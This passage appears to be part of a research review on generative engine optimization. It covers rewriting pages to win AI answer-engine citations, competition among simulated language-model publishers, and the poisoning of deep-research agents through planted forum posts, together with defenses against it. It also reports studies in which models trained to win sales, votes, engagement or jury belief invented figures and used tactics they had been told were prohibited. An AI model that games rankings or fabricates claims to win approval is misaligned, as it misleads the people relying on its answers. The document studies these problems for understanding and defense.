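| Video games | 436 | 4,360 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.89 |
| Books | 249 | 2,245 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 300 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| News | 294 | 2,375 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Debate | 142 | 880 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.54 |

Of the 54 combinations of method and domain, only three gave a statistically significant improvement: LLM guidance for retail and video games, and content improvement for retail. No method worked for answering questions, and none worked in any domain when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. Even LLM guidance in retail, the best case, left 61% of ranks unchanged and made 13% worse. Adding statistics, which did well in the first experiment, moved pages down by 0.8 places in debates.

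A page's position in the context mattered far more than any rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, because a search engine's ranking can determine that position. However, they moved the pages by hand, so they measured how much a good position helps but not how likely SEO is to achieve one.

Part of the disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues comes from the use of different measures, since a page can supply more of an answer without being cited any earlier. The choice of model may also matter. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the original queries and kind of measure but used a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, both to rewrite the pages and to answer the queries. Adding quotations raised a page's share only from 20.0 to 22.0.

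### What happens when rivals adopt the same method

To study competition, Puerto and colleagues applied the same method to one document out of ten, then to more, up to all ten. They compared the ranks of those documents with their ranks in a run where the method was not applied to any document. They report the results for their two best methods in retail and video games. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank steadily toward zero as adoption approached 100%.

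The end point follows from arithmetic. If a model ranks ten pages, their ranks always add up to 55, so the average is 5.5 both before and after all ten adopt a method. The average gain at full adoption is therefore zero, even for a method that makes every page twice as useful. (The shopping model lists only five products, but the argument still holds if every answer lists five and all the omitted products count as having the same rank.)

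The maximum average gain also shrinks as more pages adopt a method. If *m* randomly chosen pages out of ten adopt it, they can at best take the top *m* places. Their average rank then improves from 5.5 to (*m* + 1)/2, a gain of (10 − *m*)/2. One adopter can gain at most 4.5 places on average, five adopters 2.5 each, and nine 0.5 each.

The gains measured in the experiment start far below the limit, at about a third of a place for the best method, and decline gradually as more pages use the same method. The arithmetic alone would also have allowed the benefit to vanish as soon as a second page used the method.

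Even when the rank gain at full adoption is zero, a site may do worse by abstaining than by optimizing, as was the case for the ten websites. Rank gain compares an adopter's position with the one it would have if nobody optimized, but a site owner has to choose between optimizing and abstaining in the market as it is.

Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One made the missing comparison. They used five pages per query and rewrote between zero and four of the target page's rivals, using a mixture of methods. They then measured the target page's share of the answer under different strategies for that page.

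| What the target page does | Share if no rival optimizes | Average share across all five levels of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Adds quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Adds statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Uses rewrites chosen to suit the rivals' pages | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Every strategy produced a smaller share under competition. When all four rivals had optimized, pages that used a single kind of rewrite had less than the 20.0 they would have had if nobody had optimized. But pages that did nothing had even less. Adding statistics gave a page 3.1 points more than doing nothing when there was no competition, and 3.7 points more on average across the five levels of competition. For quotations, the advantage fell only from 2.0 points to 1.6. There was therefore still a reason to optimize, even when it left a page with a smaller share than if nobody had.

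The most successful strategy in the table uses a small language model that reads all five pages and picks a combination from 15 kinds of rewrite. It also caused the largest drop in faithfulness to the original source, as scored by another language model, from 8.3 without rewriting to 4.9. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or figures, and they note that the score penalizes a correct added fact as much as a false one. Some of the drop may therefore be harmless, but their data cannot show how much.

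Neither experiment let competitors revise their pages over many rounds in response to one another.

### Which claims hold on live engines

Of the factors that affect whether a model cites a page, Martinez finds the most consistent evidence for how directly the page addresses the question and how early it appears in the model's context. In an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, with 252,000 trials on six models, these two had the largest effects on which page the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while changing only the formatting had weak effects. But these results come from controlled tests in which the model already has the page.

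Rewriting a page can reduce its citations when the answer engine must first retrieve it. Kim and colleagues built SAGEO Arena, a test environment with 171,003 documents that includes retrieval and ranking. Optimizing only a page's main text made it about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 results retrieved and 16% less likely to be in the top ten after a second ranking. Citations in the final answer fell by 6%. A method can therefore succeed in a test like that of Aggarwal and colleagues and still reduce a page's citations overall.

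Audits of live engines also complicate the advice to rely on traditional SEO. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages in either an AI Overview or Google's first page of ordinary results appeared in both. Kirsten and colleagues, whose audit Martinez reviews, found that 53% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were absent from Google's top ten and 27% were absent from its top 100. Position in the model's context may still matter as much as Puerto and colleagues found, but a site's visible rank on Google is a poor guide to that position.

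Success on one engine does not reliably carry over to another, or last. AI Overviews and Gemini, both made by Google, shared fewer sources with each other than AI Overviews shared with ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found an overlap of 18% in the pages AI Overviews cited, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so a site owner who checks a few before and after rewriting a page could easily mistake this variation for success. Schulte and colleagues, who tracked four engines for 45 days, suggest asking each question seven or eight times as a starting point. In their tests, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so no page could have earned a citation in those runs.

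Aggarwal and colleagues did test a commercial engine, Perplexity, where adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1. But they uploaded the pages as files, so once again the engine did not have to find them. Other evidence comes from individual demonstrations on live services. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. This shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it works.

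The evidence is weakest on whether optimization brings more visitors, which is what site owners care about most. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that had optimized some of its pages for answer engines. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose to 3.5 times theirs as ChatGPT grew. After adjusting for this, they estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.8. A placebo test, which checks how easily such an effect would appear by chance, gave a *p*-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance.

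Martinez concludes that editing a page can change how an engine uses it after retrieving it. No technique in the survey has been shown to consistently affect, across engines and over time, whether live engines find a page or what readers then do.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Answer engines now cite many pages that other AI systems wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity by putting 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to each engine through its ordinary website. The engines cited 26,266 different pages. Of the 19,154 pages from which text could be extracted, the detector Pangram classified about 16% as AI-written.

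| Engine | AI-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's rate is probably too low, because it matches the 765 AI-written pages found divided by all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract.

The overall rate may be too low as well. Pangram made no errors on 200 texts written by people and 200 written by AI for the test. But the researchers also tried it on 105 articles from seven news and entertainment sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all of those articles, Pangram missed 31% of them.

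Most of the AI-written pages came from sites that the engines rarely cite. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. This fits with Grossman and colleagues' finding that AI Overviews and Gemini draw less on popular, educational and government websites than ordinary Google results do.

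The audit does not show that answer engines prefer AI-written text. Its overall rate of 16% is higher than the 8 to 12% that Law found in Google's top ten, but Law used different queries and counted only pages that were at least 80% AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run their questions through an ordinary search engine for comparison, and they did not assess whether the AI-written pages were accurate. Their results show how much AI-written text reaches the answers, but not how much of it is gaming, because they did not assess whether the pages' owners had produced them to win citations.

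### Spam rules for AI answers

In May 2026 Google changed its spam policies to explicitly include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which carries the same penalties as other spam. Google called the change a clarification of rules it already enforced. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the change followed a BBC investigation that had used misleading web content to influence several chatbots. Google began a spam update under the revised policy in June.

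The policy does not say where optimization ends and manipulation begins. Martinez proposes four tests for acceptable GEO: the facts stay true, readers can verify the evidence, the page informs people instead of giving commands to the model, and any commercial interest is disclosed. An invented quotation might raise a page's share of the answer as much as an accurate one, but only the accurate one would pass these tests. To apply them, Google would have to check facts as well as writing style.

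Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* discusses Google's spam rule alongside Cornell Tech research on deep-research agents, which run many searches and compile a long report with citations. These agents often read forums and other sites where anyone can post. A company can promote itself on a page it doesn't own, and penalizing that page would hurt the forum and its honest users.

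The Cornell Tech paper *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines three defenses, the simplest of which is to block sites with user-written content. When the researchers blocked eight such platforms in one open-source agent, it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality rating of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. The blocklist also doesn't cover other sites where people can post. Still, OpenAI's deep-research tool already cites almost no user-written pages (0.4% of its citations, compared with 12.1% for Google's).

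Another defense is to have a language model screen each passage before the agent uses it. The researchers calculated that screening only user-written passages would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33 to 61%, but they did not report how well such screening would work. They also tested filters that look for unnatural text and need less computation. These performed poorly because the planted passages were more fluent than real posts, so removing the least fluent text would have discarded honest contributions and kept the planted ones.

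The last defense is to check the finished report. Reports with a planted recommendation closely resembled clean reports on the same question, with a similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison favors the attacker because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. In practice, though, an engine has no verified clean report to compare against, and one added recommendation changes little of a long text.

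The researchers ran all these tests in simulation on open-source agents and did not examine how quickly forum moderators would remove planted posts. Their argument about enforcement is therefore better supported for those agents than for Google's own systems, whose defenses they could not inspect. The threat is real, since moderators of some Reddit communities reported similar attempts after an early draft of the paper appeared.

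Google also invites people to report sites that break its rules. In ordinary search, a business can look up its own rank and see which competitor has overtaken it. But Search Engine Journal points out that no dashboard shows a business whether an AI answer cited it or passed it over, so a company that loses its place to a manipulated recommendation may never know it has something to report.

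## Simulated AI publishers adapting to one ranker

The GEO experiments rewrote each page once. Real publishers can check where a page ranks, revise it and check again, while their rivals do the same. This is hard to study on the live web, because pages change for many reasons besides ranking. Researchers in a field called *competitive search* have instead studied it with mathematical models, contests among students and, more recently, simulations in which language models write the pages.

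### The publisher game

In a typical contest, several publishers compete to rank first for one search query. Each sees how the ranker ordered everyone's documents in the last round, reads the others' text and revises its own. They do not know the ranker's formula, so past rankings are their only clue to what it rewards.

Students in these contests tend to copy from documents that ranked highly before. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) found the same habit when each document competed for several related queries, though the habit was weaker when students could use AI writing tools.

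Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, built a mathematical version of the contest. Each document is a point in a space where distance stands for difference in content, and one point, *x\**, is exactly what the searcher wants. Every publisher also has an original document that it would prefer to keep, such as a plain description of its product. A publisher's payoff is

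payoff = chance of ranking first − λ × distance from its original document,

where λ (lambda) is how much the publisher minds changing its text. Readers do better when the top document is closer to *x\**. The ranker in this model measures relevance without error, so a publisher can climb only by becoming more relevant. The model therefore cannot show signal loss, but it can show whether the revisions ever stop.

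### A race that starts over

Suppose the document closest to what the searcher wants always ranks first. In a simple example with invented numbers, two publishers each choose a point on a line. Both original documents are at 0, the searcher wants a document at 1, the model squares all distances, and λ is 0.8.

While both publishers stay at 0, each has an even chance of ranking first and a payoff of 0.5. One can move to 0.1 and win for certain, with only 0.008 deducted from its payoff. The other then moves to 0.2, and they keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1, where its payoff is 0.2. Its rival can only tie, for a payoff of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it goes back to 0. The winner can then drop back to 0.1, still rank first and avoid almost the whole deduction. The rival overtakes it, and the cycle repeats.

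Madmon and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium if λ is above 0.5. They also simulated games between two publishers with randomly placed documents. Under the rule that the closest document takes everything, most games went through cycles like this one and never settled.

A game is certain to settle if every sequence of profitable revisions ends. One way to prove this is to find a quantity, called a *potential*, that rises by exactly as much as the revising publisher's payoff. If the potential has an upper limit and publishers revise only when they gain at least some minimum amount, the revisions must stop.

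Madmon and colleagues found a ranking rule with this property. With *n* publishers, it sets

chance of ranking first = 1/*n* + *a* × (rivals' average distance from *x\** − own distance from *x\**),

where the slope *a* can be at most 1/*n*. Rivals still affect a publisher's chance of winning, but they no longer affect which document is best for it to write. With squared distances and the steepest slope, that document is

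(*x\** + λ*n* × original document) / (1 + λ*n*).

In the example, both publishers would move to 1/2.6, or about 0.38, and stay there.

### What settling costs readers

The linear rule gives publishers only a weak reason to improve. Even a perfect document competing against very poor ones has at most a 2/*n* chance of ranking first, or 20% with ten publishers. In the example, ten publishers would each move only to 0.11, so readers would get a stable but much less relevant set of pages.

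Madmon and colleagues also tested a compromise called *softmax*, which makes each document's chance proportional to *e* raised to the power −β × distance. A larger β (beta) favors the closest document more strongly. This rule doesn't guarantee that publishers will settle, since they found a game in which publishers could cycle forever. Yet every game in their main simulations settled, even with β as high as 10. With β at 5 and 10, readers did better in the long run than when the closest document always won, because the publishers never stopped competing and started over. The publishers did worse, since their documents ended up further from the originals.

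The results for AI answer engines are more limited. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models an engine that blends its own knowledge with the average of the pages it retrieves, then credits publishers according to how close their pages are to the answer. Publishers who revise their pages therefore also change the answer those pages are compared with. The linear rule still guarantees that publishers settle, but only if the engine uses every publisher's page. That may be practical for a niche topic with a few publishers, but not for the whole web.

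In simulations with five publishers, giving all the credit to the closest page almost never led to a stable outcome, but it generally gave readers more relevant answers and citations than the linear and softmax rules did. The answers were less relevant only when the engine relied entirely on the five publishers' pages. A platform that chose its rule for stability alone could therefore serve readers worse.

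These proofs assume that publishers know both the ranking rule and what searchers want. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), which studies rankers that reward variety, also assumes they know the rule and notes that an unknown rule would require a different kind of game.

Publishers also have more trouble settling into an equilibrium when they compete for several queries at once, because a page has limited room. Nachimovsky and colleagues model a ranker that scores a page highest when a certain share of its text addresses the query. If two publishers compete for three queries and that share is above one half, there is no equilibrium. At exactly one half, an equilibrium exists, but publishers who always make their best available revision can cycle through revisions without reaching it.

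### Language models as publishers

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models. Their simulator, since renamed LEMSS, can run any combination of query, ranker, model and prompt. In the main experiments, four or five agents competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 commercial queries. All the agents in a game used the same small model, either Llama or Gemma, but each had a different persona, such as a professional editor or an English teacher. Each agent's prompt contained recent documents and rankings, and an instruction to stay close to its original text.

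The agents copied winners, as students do. In a student contest with four authors per query, games had an average of 3.8 distinct documents after seven rounds, when the contest ended. Llama games had 3.6 or 3.75 at the same point, depending on the prompt. The models' documents were also more similar in wording than the students'. Gemma agents copied much more, and their five-agent games ended with only about 2.5 distinct documents.

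Giving every agent the same model may explain some of this similarity, and could also explain why no agent dominated. The best agent in a game won 1.4 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 2.6 times for the best student.

Copying did little damage to the top-ranked documents, because authors who copy a relevant page also copy what makes it relevant. Three crowd workers checked each document for keyword stuffing and other spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three judged a model's document valid, compared with about 2.1 for a student's. The models' ratings fell only slightly over 30 rounds. When the researchers told Llama agents not to copy, more documents stayed distinct, but the top ones received lower ratings for quality and relevance in most rounds.

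Changing the ranker made almost no difference. The researchers tried two dense retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and the word-matching formula BM25, and found that the choice of language model mattered far more. This doesn't contradict the theory, in which stability depends on how a platform divides attention among publishers, because all three rankers listed the documents in order of score.

The agents departed from the theory in one respect, changing their documents less and less instead of racing and retreating. A likely reason is that they imitated what had won rather than working out the payoff of each revision. Once their documents resembled the winner, they had little left to imitate.

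### Training a model on the ranking

The LEMSS agents could use only the few past rankings in their prompts. In *RLRF* ("reinforcement learning from ranker feedback"), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write documents that rank higher. For each of 450 queries, the researchers ranked several versions of a document and kept the best and the worst. They then trained the model to be more likely to produce text like the best version and less likely to produce text like the worst. The researchers did not give the model the ranker's formula or scores.

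The training documents came from two methods. In the *static* method, a model wrote one document and revised it five times with no rivals. In the *dynamic* method, five copies of the model competed over several rounds, so the training examples also reflected how rivals respond. Both methods supplied one pair of documents per query.

Each trained agent then played 30 rounds against four untrained agents on each of 50 new queries. An agent with no advantage would rank first in 20% of rounds.

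| Model and training method | Wins against other models | Wins against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral, dynamic | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma, dynamic | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen, dynamic | 33% | 49% |
| Llama, dynamic | 24% | 59% |

Mistral had been the weakest of the four models before training. Its results suggest that learning how rivals behave can matter as much as learning what ranks well, which fits the success of the competitor-aware rewriting that Sourirajan and colleagues tested. But the other models fell well short of Mistral's 60%, winning about a third of rounds or less against mixed rivals, and Llama did no better than the best untrained agent.

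The researchers also tested the dynamically trained Mistral agent on rankers it had not trained with. After training on E5, it won only 27 to 29% of rounds under three other rankers, and under Contriever its lead over the best untrained agent was not statistically significant. After training on Contriever, it won 44 to 58% under three others. A publisher could therefore practice on a public ranker and gain an advantage on a secret one, but the size of the advantage would depend on which ranker it practiced on. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) found a similar dependence in agents without this training, which were better at promoting their documents when they used the same language model as the ranker.

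Only part of the trained agent's advantage came from gaming. In the first round, human annotators also rated its documents as significantly more relevant than those of its untrained rivals. In most rounds, more of its sentences were consistent with the original document. By round 30 its lead had shrunk because its rivals' text had become more like its own.

A win rate also depends on the other competitors, so if all five had the same training, they would again average 20%. When the researchers entered several trained agents in the same competition, the documents became more alike, but overall ranking performance did not change significantly.

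### CHASE, a simulation of repeated imitation

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct simulation of signal loss because it measures quality separately from ranking. It starts with documents from C-SEO Bench, using 20 queries from each of the benchmark's six domains and five to ten documents per query. It runs 20 rounds of revision and repeats the main experiment with five random seeds.

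At the start of each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, with the input shuffled each time to cancel out any effect of position, and the researchers averaged the results. To check that rank was a reasonable stand-in for visibility, they also had the model write answers with citations. A cited document outranked an uncited one 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

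To find out what the winners had in common, software then measured 25 features of every document, such as its length, number of headings, number of statistics and similarity to the query. A statistical model picked the five features that best separated the top 10% of documents from the rest. The winners' average on each of the five became the target, or *winning profile*.

GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote some of the other documents to bring them closer to this profile. The researchers might tell the model to shorten sentences or add headings, but they always told it to preserve the facts. They discarded any rewrite that changed a document's length by more than half. Winners stayed unchanged, and each of the remaining documents had, on average, a 29% chance of being rewritten in each round.

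Optimization became more widespread than the 29% rewriting rate per round suggests. Over 20 rounds, a document that never won would be rewritten about six times, and its chance of never being rewritten would be (5/7)²⁰, or about 0.1%. CHASE therefore simulates nearly universal adoption, reached within a few rounds. Martinez recommends comparing several adoption rates, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of documents. Gao and colleagues ran a control with no rewriting in two domains and, in one domain, a variant with a constant 30% chance of rewriting per round. That variant is almost the same as the original, so they did not test partial adoption.

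At the start and after every fifth round, a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The ranker, rewriter and judge came from three different model families, so that the judge would not favor text from its own family. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation ρ (rho) between how well documents fit the current winning profile and the judge's scores. A value of 1 would mean that better-fitting documents always scored higher, and 0 would mean that fit and score had no consistent relationship.

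### Winning features and quality

The correlation was lower after 20 rounds than at the start in all six domains. The table compares this change with the changes in average quality and in similarity among documents for the same query.

| Domain | Correlation of fit with quality | Average quality (1–5) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
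| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

The declines range from 0.018 in books to 0.107 for web questions and average 0.068. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each domain, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64. But fitting the profile was a poor guide to quality from the beginning. Even for web questions, where the link was strongest, fit accounted for only about 4% of the variation in quality rankings at the start and 1% at the end.

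The decline was also uneven. In retail, the correlation dropped to 0.008 by round 5 and then partly recovered. In news, it was 0.191 in round 15, higher than at the start, so an experiment that ended then would have shown an increase.

To test whether rewriting alone could cause the decline, Gao and colleagues repeated the process in three domains with random targets in place of the winning profile. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that imitating winners itself contributed to the decline.

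The runs started with different correlations, which weakens the comparison. In debate, the correlation began at 0.104 in the main experiment but at 0.009 with random targets, where it had little room to fall. A third set of debate runs began at 0.050. These values were measured before any rewriting, so chance differences between runs were as large as 0.095, more than the 0.065 decline the researchers were trying to explain.

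Average quality rose in retail, fell noticeably in books and changed by 0.08 points or less elsewhere. There is one sign of harm to readers, in the answers the model wrote from the documents. For web questions, the share of relevant points these answers covered fell by about 15 percentage points. In the other domains, similar measures moved by about 3 points or less.

The documents in CHASE also barely became more alike, even though the "CH" stands for "content homogenization", and in retail they became slightly less alike. The LEMSS agents probably converged more because they could read and copy the winning text, whereas the rewriter in CHASE received only instructions about five features and had to keep each document's facts.

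### Fit, rank and the missing ranker updates

Gao and colleagues mainly measure how closely a document fits the profile of winning documents, not where Gemini ranks it. Gemini reads the whole text, so a document can match the winners on five features and still rank low. The researchers do not report whether Gemini's ranking became a worse guide to quality, which is what matters to someone using the ranking. Their results show more directly that advice to write like the winners became less connected with writing well. The profile also changed as the documents did. In retail, for example, the strongest predictor of winning was length at the start and bold text at the end.

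The quality scores come from an AI judge. Three people rated a sample of 60 documents, and their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the judge's. That is enough agreement to separate strong documents from weak ones, but most of the changes in average quality were less than a tenth of a point. The human ratings did support the overall direction of the changes.

Another AI model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented facts in 3.4% of them. It compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so errors could accumulate. If the risk were the same each time, a document that went through six rewrites would have a 19% chance of containing at least one invented fact.

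The simulated authors are simpler than real publishers. They react to the latest ranking but don't plan ahead or consider what their rivals will do, and they receive a list of winning features that a real publisher would have to guess. Publishers who expect to compete for years might also hold back from attacking rankings. Hu (2025), which Martinez reviews, models these attacks as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by attacking, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Hu studies when the players would cooperate.

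The ranker never changed either, so the AI publishers had 20 rounds to adapt to it, whereas Google updates its ranker repeatedly. Gao and colleagues did not test whether such updates would restore the link between winning features and quality, or how long that link would last before the publishers adapted again.

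## Language models competing for sales, votes and social media engagement

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed usually has no query to answer, so its ranker predicts how each user will react to each post. People who write posts, advertisements or campaign speeches therefore compete for approval in the form of likes, viewing time, purchases or votes. Some of them now write with language models, and a company can train such a model directly on what its audience approves of.

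### How a feed orders posts

Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a system that gathers the available videos for one feed, narrows them down to about 1,000 with a small, fast model, and orders them by how likely the user is to engage with them. The signals listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* include the number of seconds a user has spent on earlier posts about each topic.

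X has published code for its feed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the ranker estimates the probability of 15 reactions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. It then combines them:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight of the reaction × its predicted probability).

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50 (invented numbers). A useful post that 10% of readers would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.15. A provocative post that 4% would like, 6% would reply to and 0.1% would report scores 0.29. The provocative post ranks higher, although fewer people like it, because an insulting reply counts as much as a grateful one.

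X's ranker scores each post independently of the other candidate posts, so improving one post does not lower a rival post's score. The improved post can still push the rival down the feed, so a post's place in the feed is a positional metric.

### What people react to and what they want

Researchers distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which are what people do on a platform, and *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want. The two can differ because many reactions are quick and automatic. Someone may linger over an infuriating post but wish they had never seen it.

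Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranker chose for each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

The tweets Twitter's ranker chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Users wanted to see tweets like the ranker's choices only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the difference in anger was larger, at 0.75, and users wanted the ranker's choices less than the newest tweets, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranker made people spend more time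 on the platform.

The researchers also reordered the same tweets, about 20 per user, by each user's stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

Meta also found a gap between the interests it inferred from users' behavior in its video feeds and the interests they reported. When it asked users how well a video matched their interests, it found that its earlier methods of guessing them had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that more than half of the interests they identified were wrong, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

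The Twitter audit compared tweets that people had already written. If writers learn what the ranker rewards, the newest tweets will become angrier too, and comparing the two timelines will not reveal that change.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and checked whether the models also became less honest. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

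GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two texts, gave its thoughts, and picked the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two versions of a text, and the researchers train it on the version that most of the audience preferred and discard the other. *Text feedback* includes this training and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two versions. That could teach it which parts of a text worked.

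To detect misbehavior, the researchers showed GPT-4o each source with the text written from it and asked a yes-or-no question. For sales, they asked whether the pitch involved unfair or deceptive commercial conduct, in terms taken from American consumer law. For "disinformation", they asked whether the text contained any number that was not in the source. A true figure from elsewhere would therefore count as disinformation, but a lie without numbers would not. They also asked whether speeches used populist language and whether posts encouraged dangerous or illegal acts.

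Human checkers agreed with 18 of 20 sampled answers for each question except the one about dangerous acts, where they agreed with 16.

### The numbers behind the headline results

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The first number in each pair is the margin above an even split, so "sales up 6.3%" means the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The second is a relative change in a rate that started low.

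| Task, model and training method | Wins against untrained self | Misbehavior measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Numbers not in source | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
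| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Numbers not in source | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Numbers not in source | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Numbers not in source | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The social media pair is the only one in which both figures come from a single trained model. In the sales pair, the gain comes from one training method and the deception figure from the other. In the election pair, the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen.

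The social media result is also the most reliable. Posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024, and the rate barely varied over three runs of the detector. In one example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, while the article had given at least 78.

The sales result is much weaker, with about 27 deceptive pitches after training compared with 23 before. Two of the three detector runs gave the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third.

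Misbehavior rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and question. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which won more likes while containing fewer unsupported numbers. Before training, Llama's posts had contained far more unsupported numbers than Qwen's, and training narrowed the gap.

Unsupported numbers cannot explain most of Qwen's gain in engagement. If every post with such a number had won, instead of half of them, Qwen's win rate would have risen by only 2.4 percentage points. It rose by 7.5, so at least two thirds of the gain must have come from posts that the detector did not flag, perhaps because their writing was livelier.

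### Why instructions to be truthful did not help

The prompts included instructions to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts of the article, but training rewarded only the audience's choice. The simulated readers saw two posts but not the article, so they could not check a number against it. A post with an invented figure could win and become a training example, even though it broke the instructions.

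*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, without rival persuaders. Models played prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and had three turns to convince a juror played by another model. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. The reward was based almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt increased. After 100 training steps with a skeptical juror, the models made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one.

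When the prompt explained which tactics were acceptable, the models used 6 to 14% fewer unacceptable ones before training, but the effect faded as training went on. In their written reasoning, the models correctly identified prohibited tactics but still used them. Models taught to recognize fabrications became almost perfect at it but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Deducting points for each unacceptable tactic worked better, and the models used less than half as many. But their persuasiveness rose by only about 25%, compared with 75% or more after training without penalties. Starting with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved the tradeoff.

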